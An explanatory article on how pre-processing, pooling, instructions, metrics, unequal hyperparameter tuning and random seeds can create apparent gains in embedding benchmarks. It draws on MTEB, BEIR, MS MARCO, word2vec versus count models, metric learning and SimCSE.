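# Reproducibility of embedding evaluations: how pre-processing, hyperparameters and pipeline differences can create apparent gains

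## What does an embedding benchmark score measure?

A text embedding model turns a piece of text into a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, called an embedding. Developers train these models so that texts with related meanings get nearby vectors. A search engine can then embed a question and every document in its collection, and return the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's. Embeddings also help to classify texts, group them by subject, or estimate whether two sentences mean the same thing.

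Embedding benchmarks rank models by how well their vectors do these jobs. A benchmark supplies texts, correct answers and a formula for calculating a score, such as 0.43. Researchers usually argue for a new method by showing that it scores higher than the best earlier one. But the score depends on both the model and the evaluation pipeline, which is every step from the raw benchmark data to the published score. In *MTEB*, the paper behind the field's current reference leaderboard, Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022) warned that pre-processing and hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose rather than ones the model learns from data) can affect results. Readers then cannot tell whether an improvement simply comes from "a favorable evaluation pipeline".

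### How close are two vectors?

Two measures of closeness dominate. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For a query vector $q$ and a document vector $d$ with an angle $\theta$ between them,

$$q \cdot d = \|q\| \, \|d\| \cos\theta$$

where $\|q\|$ and $\|d\|$ are the vectors' lengths. Cosine similarity is $\cos\theta$ alone. As *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) puts it, cosine captures only the angle, while the dot product captures both lengths as well.

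Dot product and cosine similarity can rank documents differently. For a query at (1, 1), document A at (1, 1) and document B at (3, 1), the dot product ranks B first (4 versus 2), while cosine similarity ranks A first (1 versus about 0.89). Normalizing the vectors first, by dividing each by its own length so that all have length 1, removes the disagreement.

The right similarity measure depends on how the developers trained the model. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) derives cases in simple linear models where cosine similarity gives arbitrary answers. A reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026), accepts the result but attributes it to a mismatch between the training objective and the evaluation measure, and argues that properly normalized embeddings do not have the problem. For benchmarking, both papers imply that the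 similarity measure is part of the model's specification, so an evaluator who changes it is testing something slightly different.

### MS MARCO, BEIR and MTEB

Microsoft built MS MARCO from about a million questions sampled from Bing's search logs and 8.8 million web passages collected to go with them (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, *MS MARCO*, 2016). Human editors wrote answers and marked the passages they had used. Those marks serve as the relevance judgements, the record of which documents count as correct answers to each query. In the passage ranking task, a system has to place the marked passage as high as it can, and the leaderboard's official metric is MRR@10 (defined below). The editors did not have to mark every good passage. *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (2021) reports that 94% of the nearly 7,000 development queries have just one known relevant passage, and that the top result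 of a modern ranker often looks better than the marked one. After collecting crowd workers' preferences between the two, the paper concluded that MS MARCO may no longer be able to detect real improvements.

BEIR tests retrieval "zero-shot", on search tasks for which the model had no training examples. Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021), in *BEIR*, gathered 18 datasets covering nine tasks, including fact checking, biomedical search and finding duplicate questions. They chose nDCG@10 as the single metric because some of the datasets grade relevance on several levels, which MRR does not take into account. The headline score is the unweighted average over datasets. TREC-COVID has 50 queries and Quora has 10,000, so one TREC-COVID query carries 200 times the weight of one Quora query. The average can also hide large differences between models on individual datasets. Kamalloo, Thakur and colleagues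 (2023), in *Resources for Brewing BEIR*, reported an average of 0.429 for BM25, the classic formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and 0.428 for a neural model named uniCOIL. On Quora, however, BM25 led by 0.789 to 0.662, and on Natural Questions it trailed by 0.329 to 0.425.

MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, tests embeddings on other tasks as well as search. The 2022 version has 58 datasets covering eight types of task and 112 languages, and takes its retrieval datasets and their evaluation from BEIR. Retrieval keeps nDCG@10 as its main metric. Classification uses the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the embeddings, clustering uses a measure of agreement with known groups, and sentence similarity uses the rank correlation between cosine similarities and human ratings. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung et al., 2025) expanded the collection to over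 500 tasks in more than 250 languages. Its new English benchmark has 41 tasks and leaves out MS MARCO and Natural Questions because developers often train on them.

The English benchmark now has two overall averages, as *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) explains: one over all tasks, and one that first averages within each task type. The two can rank models differently. In the original 2022 English results, SGPT-5.8B-msmarco, a retrieval model trained on MS MARCO, beats GTR-XL, another retrieval model, by 58.81 to 58.42 (out of 100) when all datasets count equally. When the seven task types count equally, GTR-XL leads by about 58.1 to 57.2. SGPT is stronger at retrieval, which has 15 datasets in the first average but only one seventh of the weight in the second.

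### One query through the pipeline

One query in MS MARCO is "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada". (OSAP is Ontario's student aid programme.) A passage that the editors marked as relevant lists the qualifying immigration statuses. Dense retrieval, which ranks passages by how similar their embeddings are to the query's, has to find that passage among 8.8 million. The model encodes queries and passages separately, so the evaluator can compute all the passage embeddings in advance.

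The evaluator starts by preparing the text. MS MARCO passages have no titles, but documents in many other BEIR datasets do, and the evaluator can join the title to the body or drop it. The evaluator must also decide how to handle long documents. Thakur and colleagues fed their neural models only the first 512 word pieces of each document, while MTEB sets no limit and leaves any truncation to the model. Kamalloo and colleagues found that most papers with BEIR scores do not discuss how they handle long documents, though most researchers apparently truncate them.

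Many models expect an instruction, a short text before the input that states the task or the input's role. Models in the E5 family, for example, take "query:" before the question and "passage:" before each passage. In *Maintaining MTEB*, Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce developers' reported scores and found that some models change the instruction with the type of task, some add it to both queries and passages, and others add it only to queries. The wording can also vary, but MTEB tests only one wording per task, a practice that Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) criticize in *One prompt is not enough*.

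Next, a tokenizer splits the string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A rare string like "osap" will probably be split into several tokens. The length limit is measured in tokens and includes those in the instruction. Authors often name the model but not the limit they set, which can be lower than the model's maximum.

The network now produces one vector for each token, and each vector reflects the surrounding text. The unstated choices at this step include the exact version of the weights and the numerical precision. Some models have further settings. Chung and colleagues mention one that loads different add-on weights for different tasks, and another that encodes in more than one stage.

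Pooling is the rule for combining a text's token vectors into one vector. Among the models in the original MTEB comparison, BERT uses the plain mean of the token vectors, SGPT uses a weighted mean, and an OpenAI model uses the vector of the last token. If an evaluator picks the wrong rule, the software still returns a vector of the right size and the run continues without an error, but the score is different.

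The evaluator may then normalize the vectors before comparing the query with the passages by cosine similarity or dot product. These choices can affect the score because some models do not normalize their output. With millions of passages, the evaluator also chooses between comparing the query with every passage and using an approximate index, which is faster but can miss some of the nearest vectors.

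Sorting the passages by similarity gives a ranking, but the handling of ties can go unreported. The standard scoring program, trec_eval, ranks documents only by their scores and ignores their order in the results file, so the program itself must order passages with equal scores. The Python interface described in *Pytrec_eval* (2018) deliberately copies this behaviour.

Finally, the program looks up the top results in the relevance judgements and treats any passage without a judgement as irrelevant. Suppose the model puts a good explanation of OSAP eligibility at rank 1, but the editors never marked it. The model gets no credit for that explanation, and the marked passage drops to rank 2.

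### From ranks to a score

The reciprocal rank of a query is one divided by the rank of its first relevant result. MRR@10 is the average of this value over all queries, counting it as zero when none of the first ten results is relevant.

The other metric, nDCG@10, uses every relevant result in the first ten. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey of neural search, gives this definition:

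$$\text{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{2^{rel_i} - 1}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG@10} = \frac{\text{DCG@10}}{\text{IDCG@10}}$$

Here $rel_i$ is the relevance grade of the result at rank $i$. If there are only two grades, it is 1 for a relevant result and 0 for an irrelevant one. The logarithm reduces the credit for results at lower ranks. IDCG@10 is the DCG@10 of the best possible ordering, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

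When each query has exactly one relevant document, nDCG depends only on that document's rank, as *Do Static Embeddings Add Value to Hybrid Dutch Retrieval?* (2026) notes of its own test sets. IDCG is then 1, and the formula reduces to $1/\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$.

| Rank of the one relevant document | Reciprocal rank (cutoff 10) | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.631 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
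| 5 | 0.200 | 0.387 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.289 |
| 11 or lower | 0 | 0 |

Moving a query's only relevant document from rank 2 to rank 1 raises that query's nDCG from 0.631 to 1, a gain of 0.369. In a test set of 50 queries, this adds about 0.7 points to the average (a point is 0.01), so one swap on one query can produce a visible gain. Among the 6,980 development queries of MS MARCO, the same swap would add about 0.005 points. TREC-COVID has only 50 queries, but each has hundreds of relevant documents, which makes the effect smaller. With ten or more equally relevant documents, the swap adds about 0.16 points.

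The two metrics can also disagree about which system is better. Suppose system A ranks the relevant document first for one query and misses the top ten for another, while system B ranks it second and third. A has the higher MRR (0.50 to 0.42), but B has the higher nDCG (0.57 to 0.50). A given difference in score also doesn't have a constant meaning. *Significant Improvements over the State of the Art?* (2021) makes this point about MRR. As the table shows, moving from rank 10 to rank 5 adds 0.1, while moving from rank 2 to rank 1 adds 0.5.

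Chance affects rankings even on large test sets. In a later paper also titled *MS MARCO*, Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021) redrew the leaderboard's query set at random 1,000 times. The top passage-ranking entry kept first place in 72.7% of the draws.

The judgements behind a score are also opinions. The survey cites 60% as a common figure for the overlap between two assessors, and a system's score can change quite a bit with the assessor. The order of systems changes much less, with rank correlations consistently above 0.9, although small differences between systems are less reliable. A score of 0.43 therefore means little by itself, but researchers can use the difference between two scores on the same test, ideally one with the proposed innovation and one without it.

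### A reproducible score and a fair comparison

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) distinguishes three ways to confirm a result. Repeatability means that the same team gets the same result again with the same setup, as when a researcher reliably repeats her own computation (Ferro and Kelly, 2018, *SIGIR Initiative to Implement ACM Artifact Review and Badging*). Reproducibility means that a different team gets the result with the same setup, for example by running the original code and model weights. Replicability means that a different team gets it with a different setup, using code and other materials that it developed independently. Older papers may use the last two terms the other way round, because the ACM swapped them in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020).

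All three concern whether a number comes out again. None of them settles whether two numbers belong side by side. Imagine a team that reports 0.440 for its new model and 0.430 for an older one. It split long documents into passages for the new model, and for the old model it cut them after 512 tokens. The team releases everything, and a second team gets 0.440 and 0.430 to the last digit. Both scores are reproducible in the ACM's sense. But nobody has run the old model on split documents. Suppose it would score 0.442 there. Writing $s$ for the score,

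$$\underbrace{s(\text{new, split}) - s(\text{old, cut})}_{+1.0 \text{ points}} = \underbrace{s(\text{new, split}) - s(\text{old, split})}_{-0.2 \text{ points}} + \underbrace{s(\text{old, split}) - s(\text{old, cut})}_{+1.2 \text{ points}}$$

The left side is the published gain. The first term on the right is the method's own contribution, with documents split for both models, and it is negative. The difference in document handling is a confound, meaning a difference between two experiments, other than the one under study, that could explain their results. Rerunning the two original experiments repeats the confound, so it confirms the published gain but doesn't show how much of that gain comes from the method. Replication may not help either, because a third team that writes its own code but follows the paper's description faithfully will also split documents for one model and cut them for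 the other. Kamalloo and colleagues warn against this mixture and argue that handling long documents consistently probably matters more than picking the best way to handle them.

Running every model with identical settings can make a comparison unfair. BGE, another family of embedding models, expects fixed instructions called prefixes, and it scored far below its reported results on MTEB until the maintainers added support for them. A comparison has to run each model as its developers intended and match everything that is not part of the claim, so authors need to state what they are claiming. If the imaginary team had proposed "our model plus passage splitting", its one-point gain over the old system would be real, but the gain is only apparent when the team credits it to the model.

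A shared benchmark like MTEB fixes the datasets, task categories and metrics, but the instruction, length limit and pooling rule still come with each model, and its developers decide how much to tune it. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) expresses a widespread view when it says that MTEB makes one model's score directly comparable with another's, which is true only of the parts it fixes. MTEB now stores the model configuration and task parameters next to each result file, according to *MVEB* (2026), an extension of the benchmark to video, so readers can look up a run's settings, but not the tuning that came before it.

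## How much of a new method's lead comes from its hyperparameters?

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released word2vec, a program that trains a small neural network to produce a vector for each word (today's models produce one for a whole text). Linguists had been building word vectors for decades by counting which words appear near each other. The dispute over whether the new vectors were better led researchers to trace much of a celebrated gain to hyperparameters.

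Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski (2014), in *Don't count, predict!*, ran the first systematic comparison of "count" models and "predict" models of the word2vec kind. They trained 36 count models and 48 predict models on the same 2.8 billion tokens of text. When they compared the best model of each kind for each test, the predict models won on 13 of 14 scores and tied on the other. The predict models scored 91% on a set of synonym questions, against 76% for the count models, and 68% on a set of analogy questions, against 49%. All three researchers had experience building count models and admitted to a secret wish to find that "it is all hype", but they ended up recommending the predict models to everyone.

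Baroni and colleagues' study was careful by the standards of the field. They used the same text for count and predict models, tried a similar number of settings for each, and checked what happened when the settings were badly chosen. On a well-known set of word pairs that people had rated for relatedness, the predict model with the worst overall ranking scored 60, while the worst-ranked count model scored 16. They conceded that options they hadn't tried might have improved the count vectors "somewhat".

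A year later, Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015) tried some of those options in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*. They concluded that much of the new methods' lead came from settings that word2vec included, and that the old methods could use most of these settings too.

### Four ways to make a word vector

The paper compares four methods, all of which start from a list $D$ of word-context pairs. A word's contexts are the words within a fixed window around it, for example two words to either side. Let $\#(w,c)$ be the number of times the pair of word $w$ and context $c$ appears in $D$, $\#(w)$ and $\#(c)$ the total numbers of pairs with that word and with that context, and $|D|$ the length of the list.

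The first method uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word and a context occur together than they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(w,c) = \log \frac{\#(w,c)\cdot|D|}{\#(w)\cdot\#(c)}$$

Positive PMI, or PPMI, replaces negative values with zero. A word's vector is then its row in a huge table with one column per context word, and most entries are zero.

The second method compresses this table with singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD factorizes the table into three matrices, $U \Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds weights in decreasing order. Keeping the 500 largest weights leaves a vector of 500 numbers for each word.

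Skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), one of the algorithms in word2vec, starts by giving every word and every context a random vector. For each word-context pair in the text, it adjusts the two vectors to raise their dot product. It also draws $k$ random contexts, called negative samples, and lowers the word's dot product with those.

GloVe learns vectors for each word $w$ and context $c$ so that their dot product, plus a learned constant for each, approximates $\log \#(w,c)$, where $\#(w,c)$ is the number of times $w$ and $c$ occur together.

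SGNS looks quite unlike counting. But Levy and Goldberg had shown in 2014 that its training objective reaches its optimum when

$$\vec{w}\cdot\vec{c} = \text{PMI}(w,c) - \log k$$

So the network approximates, up to a constant shift, the same PMI table that the count methods compute directly. In a talk titled *word embeddings what, how and whither*, Goldberg called word embeddings "the same old distributional word similarity in a shiny new dress". If that is right, the large gap Baroni and colleagues found needs another explanation.

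### Eight settings that the old methods could borrow

Levy and colleagues went through the papers and code of word2vec and GloVe and identified eight design choices that other methods could adopt. Some of these appear in the papers only in passing, and others only in the code.

Three of the hyperparameters change the input. With a *dynamic window*, nearby context words count for more than distant ones. In a five-word window, word2vec uses weights of 5/5, 4/5, 3/5, 2/5 and 1/5, from nearest to farthest. *Subsampling* randomly removes occurrences of very frequent words. If a word makes up a fraction $f$ of the text, the program deletes each occurrence with probability $1-\sqrt{t/f}$, where $t$ is 0.00001, so a word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences. *Rare-word deletion* happens before the program forms the windows, so it brings the remaining words closer together.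 Its effect was small in early experiments, and the team did not study it further.

Two settings change the association measure. *Shifted PMI* takes the constant $\log k$ from SGNS and applies it to the count table:

$$\text{SPPMI}(w,c) = \max(\text{PMI}(w,c) - \log k,\ 0)$$

*Context distribution smoothing* deals with a known weakness of PMI, its bias towards rare words. When word2vec draws negative samples, it first raises all context counts to the power 0.75, which makes rare contexts more likely to come up. The same trick works inside PMI:

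$$\text{PMI}_\alpha(w,c) = \log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P_\alpha(c)}, \qquad P_\alpha(c) = \frac{\#(c)^\alpha}{\sum_{c'}\#(c')^\alpha}$$

An invented list of one million pairs illustrates what these two do. It has 99 common contexts that appear 10,000 times each and 625 rare ones that appear 16 times each. The word "wine" is in 2,000 of the pairs: 200 times with the common context "drink", 80 times with the common context "old" and once, by accident, with the rare context "zeppelin". For "zeppelin", PMI is $\log(1 \times 1{,}000{,}000 / (2{,}000 \times 16)) = \log 31.25 = 3.44$, using natural logarithms. For "drink" it is $\log 10 = 2.30$, so the single accidental pair gets a higher PMI than a sensible pair that occurs 200 times.

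With $\alpha = 0.75$, a count of 10,000 becomes 1,000 and a count of 16 becomes 8, and the sum over all contexts is $99 \times 1{,}000 + 625 \times 8 = 104{,}000$. The probability of "zeppelin" rises from 0.000016 to $8/104{,}000$, or 0.000077. This lowers its PMI to 1.87, below that of "drink".

| Context of "wine" | PMI | Smoothed (α = 0.75) | Shifted (k = 5) | Smoothed and shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
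| zeppelin (1 time) | 3.44 | 1.87 | 1.83 | 0.26 |
| drink (200 times) | 2.30 | 2.34 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| old (80 times) | 1.39 | 1.43 | 0 | 0 |

The shift subtracts $\log 5 = 1.61$ from everything and sets weak associations like "old" to zero.

The last three settings change the finished vectors. SGNS and GloVe learn a vector for each context as well as for each word, and *adding context vectors* means using the sum of the two. Two words then count as similar if they appear in similar contexts or near each other. *Eigenvalue weighting* applies to SVD, where the word vectors are the rows of $U\Sigma^p$. The textbook choice is $p=1$, but $p=0.5$ is also possible, and $p=0$ drops the weights. *Vector normalization* to length 1 worked best in early tests, so the team used it everywhere.

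Levy and colleagues measured how much five of the settings affect scores by comparing the best achievable score on eight tests with and without each one. The numbers below are the extremes over all methods and tests.

| Setting | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic window | −3.3 points (GloVe) | +2.1 (SVD) |
| Subsampling | −12.2 (PPMI) | +4.0 (SVD) |
| More than one negative sample, or shifted PMI | −14.9 (SVD) | +4.9 (PPMI) |
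| Context distribution smoothing | −0.3 (SVD) | +9.2 (PPMI) |
| Added context vectors | −8.9 (GloVe) | +4.7 (GloVe) |

Smoothing is the only one of these hyperparameters that is safe to use without tuning. It helps PPMI most, by about three points per test on average. More negative samples helped SGNS on every test, but the corresponding shift hurt SVD on every test, so researchers can't simply copy a setting from one method to another. The choice of eigenvalue weighting, which most readers of a paper would never notice, also matters a great deal. With a two-word window, SVD averaged 0.551 on word similarity with the textbook $p=1$ and 0.612 with $p=0$.

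### Word vectors before and after the settings were shared

The team trained 672 sets of vectors on English Wikipedia (1.5 billion tokens), covering every combination of the remaining settings. Six of the eight tests use word pairs that people have rated for similarity, scored by rank correlation as in MTEB's sentence-similarity tasks. The other two use analogy questions, such as "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to what?" Google's set has about 19,000 usable questions, half of them grammatical, and Microsoft's has about 7,000, all grammatical ("good is to best as smart is to smartest").

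The table compares the methods with a two-word window, first with all the extras switched off and then with settings tuned separately for each method and test. To avoid tuning on the test questions, the team split each test in two, chose the settings on one half and scored them on the other. The similarity column is the unweighted average over the six sets.

| Method | Similarity: basic → tuned | Google analogies: basic → tuned | Microsoft analogies: basic → tuned |
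|---|---|---|---|
| PPMI | 0.553 → 0.611 | 0.650 → 0.677 | 0.439 → 0.535 |
| SVD | 0.612 → 0.633 | 0.498 → 0.591 | 0.412 → 0.468 |
| SGNS | 0.585 → 0.630 | 0.552 → 0.689 | 0.592 → 0.644 |
| GloVe | 0.532 → 0.573 | 0.465 → 0.666 | 0.576 → 0.591 |

On word similarity, SVD and SGNS end up practically equal. On Google's analogies, the older PPMI method leads by ten points when all the optional settings are switched off and trails SGNS by one when they are all tuned. Choosing the settings directly on the test data would have added only about one more point on average, so the gains from tuning did not come mainly from overfitting. In three of the six similarity tests, tuning over the larger range of settings helped more than training on seven times as much text.

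The same data can reproduce the kind of comparison that Baroni and colleagues made. With word2vec's recommended settings, SGNS averages 0.608 on the similarity sets. Basic PPMI gets 0.553 and basic SVD with textbook weighting gets 0.551, so SGNS appears to lead by more than five points. When PPMI also uses the recommended settings, it ties with SGNS. SVD with the same settings and $p=0$ reaches 0.629, two points above SGNS.

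Levy and colleagues attribute the earlier result to the word2vec models' use of smoothing and negative sampling, which had no counterpart in the count models, and to the SVD models' use of $p=1$. Baroni and colleagues had tried 36 combinations of window, weighting formula and compression for the count models, but none contained the settings that mattered most, so the tuning was unequal even though the number of attempts was matched. The explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because the 2014 study used CBOW, word2vec's other algorithm, and not SGNS. But when Levy and colleagues ran CBOW with the recommended settings, it came first only on Microsoft's analogies.

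SGNS kept some advantages. On Microsoft's analogies, it led PPMI by about 11 points and SVD by more than 17. The authors guess that grammatical relations depend on contexts like determiners and function words, which SGNS may weight better, or on negative associations, which PPMI discards. On Google's analogies, with each method's best window, SGNS led PPMI by 3.7 points. SGNS was also the fastest to train and needed the least memory, while the count methods could not handle the larger text collection.

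The comparison with GloVe is less reliable. SGNS beat GloVe on every test, contrary to what GloVe's developers had reported. But the search covered 144 versions of SGNS and only 24 of GloVe, partly because GloVe's design rules out shifting and smoothing. The team also left GloVe's own weighting formula at its default. GloVe may therefore have needed more tuning for a fair comparison, which is the same complaint Levy and colleagues had made about the count models.

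### Image embeddings under equal tuning

Five years later, researchers found the same problem with image embeddings. In deep metric learning, a network learns to place pictures of the same thing close together, and researchers compete mostly over the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimize. The two classics are the contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart, and the triplet loss, which requires each image to be closer to a matching image than to a non-matching one by some margin. Researchers often claimed that their new losses more than doubled the accuracy of these two.

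Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, examined how those papers made their comparisons. Some had switched to a stronger network. Before any metric learning, the nearest image showed a matching bird 41.1% of the time with one common network and 51.1% with another, so changing the network alone could account for a large gain. The code for one 2019 paper included a trick that the paper didn't mention and that its authors estimated added two points. In most of the papers, the researchers had no separate validation data and used test accuracy to choose their settings or decide when to stop training.

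The classic losses had also been tested with poor settings. Many of their low scores apparently came from a 2016 paper that used only a small fraction of the available pairs and triplets in each training batch and set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1. Later authors mostly copied those scores instead of running the classic losses themselves.

In their own comparison, Musgrave and colleagues used the same pretrained network, embedding size, image cropping, batch size and optimizer for 13 losses, plus one combined with a method for selecting training pairs. They varied only the hyperparameters of the loss itself. For each loss, they tuned these with 50 rounds of Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings to try. Each round trained four models, each with a different quarter of the training classes held out for validation. The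 search did not use the test classes. They then trained with the best settings ten times and reported the average.

The results below are the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour, found using the joined embeddings of the four models, belongs to the same class.

| Loss (year) | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive (2006) | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
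| Triplet (2006) | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| CosFace (2018) | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace (2019) | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| SoftTriple (2019) | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |

On birds, the 2006 contrastive loss scores highest. The paper describes the trend over the years as "a relatively flat line", which is slightly too harsh, because the best newer losses lead the contrastive loss by three to four points on cars and products. The uncertainty on each figure is only about half a point, so the improvement is real, but it is 4 or 5% rather than the 100% the papers had claimed.

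Holding settings fixed can also make a comparison unfair. One loss, FastAP, did badly in the main experiments, which used batches of 32 images, but caught up with the others when the team repeated the bird experiment with batches of 256. The smaller batch size suits most methods but put FastAP at a disadvantage, and more rounds of tuning would not have helped because the search could not change the batch size.

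*Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning* (2020), which appeared at about the same time, covers many of the same flaws. According to Musgrave and colleagues, it tuned hyperparameters over a small grid around the original papers' values and did not address the use of test data during training.

### How extra trials become extra points

Unequal tuning can produce a gain even when both sides search the same settings honestly, simply because one side searches longer. Suppose a researcher trains a model $n$ times with different settings and reports the best score. If the scores are independent draws from a distribution with density $f$ and cumulative distribution $F$, the chance that all of them lie below $x$ is $F(x)^n$, and the expected best score is

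$$E[\max] = \int x \, n f(x) F(x)^{n-1}\, dx$$

Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, worked out the expected best of $n$ normally distributed scores. It equals the mean plus the standard deviation times a constant that depends only on $n$. If all the settings are equally good and the scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 4 trials will be 1.0 points above the mean on average, the best of 10 will be 1.5 points above, and the best of 40 will be 2.2 points above. A team that gives its new method 40 trials and the baseline 4 can therefore expect a lead of about 1.1 points even if the two methods are identical.

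This assumes that the team reports the same scores it used for choosing. If it chooses on validation data and reports a separate test score, Bajgar and colleagues show that the bonus shrinks in proportion to the correlation $\rho$ between the two:

$$E[\text{test score of the chosen model}] = \mu_{\text{test}} + \rho\,\sigma_{\text{test}}\,m_n$$

where $\mu_{\text{test}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the test scores, and $m_n$ is 1.0, 1.5 or 2.2 in the example. With a correlation of 0.5, the lead of 1.1 points falls to less than 0.6. With no correlation it disappears, and in some of their experiments the correlation was close to zero. A high correlation means that the chosen model really is better on the test, and another team could confirm its score, but the extra trials would still be the reason for the lead.

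In practice two methods rarely have the same distribution of scores, and which one wins can depend on the budget. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report the expected best validation score for every number of trials up to the number they ran. A team that has run $N$ random trials can estimate it without training anything more:

$$\hat{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\left(\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\right)$$

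Here $\hat{P}$ is the share of the $N$ observed scores at or below (or strictly below) $v$. If three trials gave scores of 42, 43 and 44, the formula for a budget of two trials gives them weights of 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, so the expected best score is 43.4.

Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression, a simple classifier, with a convolutional neural network on a task in which a model sorts sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. They ran 50 trials of each with randomly chosen hyperparameters. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than about 10 trials, but the neural network overtook it with more. Two teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions in honest experiments if one ran 5 trials and the other ran 50.

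They also estimated how much tuning went into published scores. For a well-known question-answering model, the expected best score matched the published one only after about 55 trials, or 18 days on a graphics processor. The original paper reported no such tuning. On another task, four competing models needed between 2 and 20 trials to match their published scores, and their ranking changed with the tuning budget. Such omissions were typical of the field. In a random sample of 50 papers with experiments from a major 2018 language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the range of values searched.

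Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average because it allows the same trial to be drawn twice. In the example above, the three possible pairs of different trials have maxima of 43, 44 and 44, which average 43.7, whereas the original estimate is 43.4. In one of their simulations, the underestimate made the weaker of two networks look better. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, accepted the proof but found that the corrected estimate varies more from sample to sample. In their test with 15 to 30 trials per model, it ranked the wrong model first more often than the original did, so they still recommend the original.

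Neither version makes two searches equal. *Show Your Work* points out that a popular model may start with better search ranges because many people have already worked on it, and nobody counts those trials. The paper also offers a rule for reading results. If a method wins with the smaller budget, giving it more trials won't overturn the result, but a method that wins with the larger budget may have won because of the extra trials.

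### Lucky and unlucky seeds

The example's standard deviation of 1 point is close to those measured for real sentence embeddings. SimCSE, a popular method from 2021, trains without labelled data and is usually scored by its average over seven sentence-similarity tests. *Unsupervised hard Negative Augmentation for contrastive learning* (2024) lists ten SimCSE runs that differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Their scores range from 73.95 to 76.51, with an average of 75.16 and a standard deviation of 0.79. The formula for the best of ten predicts a top score of about 76.4. *Unveiling Key Aspects of Fine-Tuning in Sentence Embeddings* (2024) found a standard deviation of 0.81 over ten seeds, and warned that selecting seeds can make an unstable method look better than it is.

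The score that papers usually quote for SimCSE is 76.25, more than a point above that ten-run average. Its developers fixed the seed at 42, as *Non-Linguistic Supervision for Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings* (2022) notes, so the gap isn't evidence that they searched for a good one. That paper's own average over five seeds was 75.74. Seed 42 gave only 75.32 in the list of ten, so even the same seed doesn't guarantee the same score in another laboratory. *JTCSE* (2025) reports getting only about 74 from the official code with default settings. The researchers then brought SimCSE back up to about 76 by adding unlabelled sentences from SICK-R, which also supplies one of the seven tests. The resulting score is close to the published one, but it comes from a different baseline.

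A new method's lead over SimCSE depends on which SimCSE score its developers report. The 2024 paper with the ten runs also ran its own method with the same ten seeds. The method beat SimCSE every time, by 1.8 points on average, but its average lead over the published 76.25 would be only 0.7. The gain in *HiCL* (2023) held up less well. *HiCL* tuned its method on one seed and then tried others without retuning. The averages were lower throughout, which the authors acknowledge may have narrowed the gap to the baselines.

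### Who gets the tuning in current embedding research?

Researchers who train text embeddings still have to choose a learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, and the best value depends on the model. *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025) found that a newer family of base models needs a higher rate than older ones to give satisfactory results. Using the traditional rate for both would make the newer family look worse than it is. *Linear-Time and Constant-Memory Text Embeddings Based on Recurrent Language Models* (2026) found that Mamba2, an alternative to the usual transformer network, also needed a considerably higher rate to be competitive. It compared rates by mean score on MTEB's English benchmark, which is the kind of feedback from test data that Musgrave and colleagues criticized.

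Some recent papers tune hyperparameters for one method, use them for the others too, and describe the shared settings as fair. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* compares ways of measuring similarity during training. It chose the learning rate for each model while training with cosine similarity, then used that rate for all the alternatives. *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short* (2025) tests whether a retrieval model learns more when it also imitates a stronger ranking model, a technique called distillation. It chose hyperparameters by training one model with distillation and applied them to every model. The results for cosine similarity and distillation may well be deserved, but both studies trained the alternatives with settings chosen for a competitor.

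Extra training for the winner has a similar effect. *One Model Is Enough* (2026) tests combinations of three training losses, each for 30 passes through the data. It then trains only the best one for 80 passes at a lower learning rate, which raises the share of relevant documents found in the first ten results from 0.595 to 0.607. The paper reports both scores, so readers can fairly compare the other combinations with 0.595. If it had reported only the final score, the 1.2-point gain from longer training would have looked like a benefit of combining the losses.

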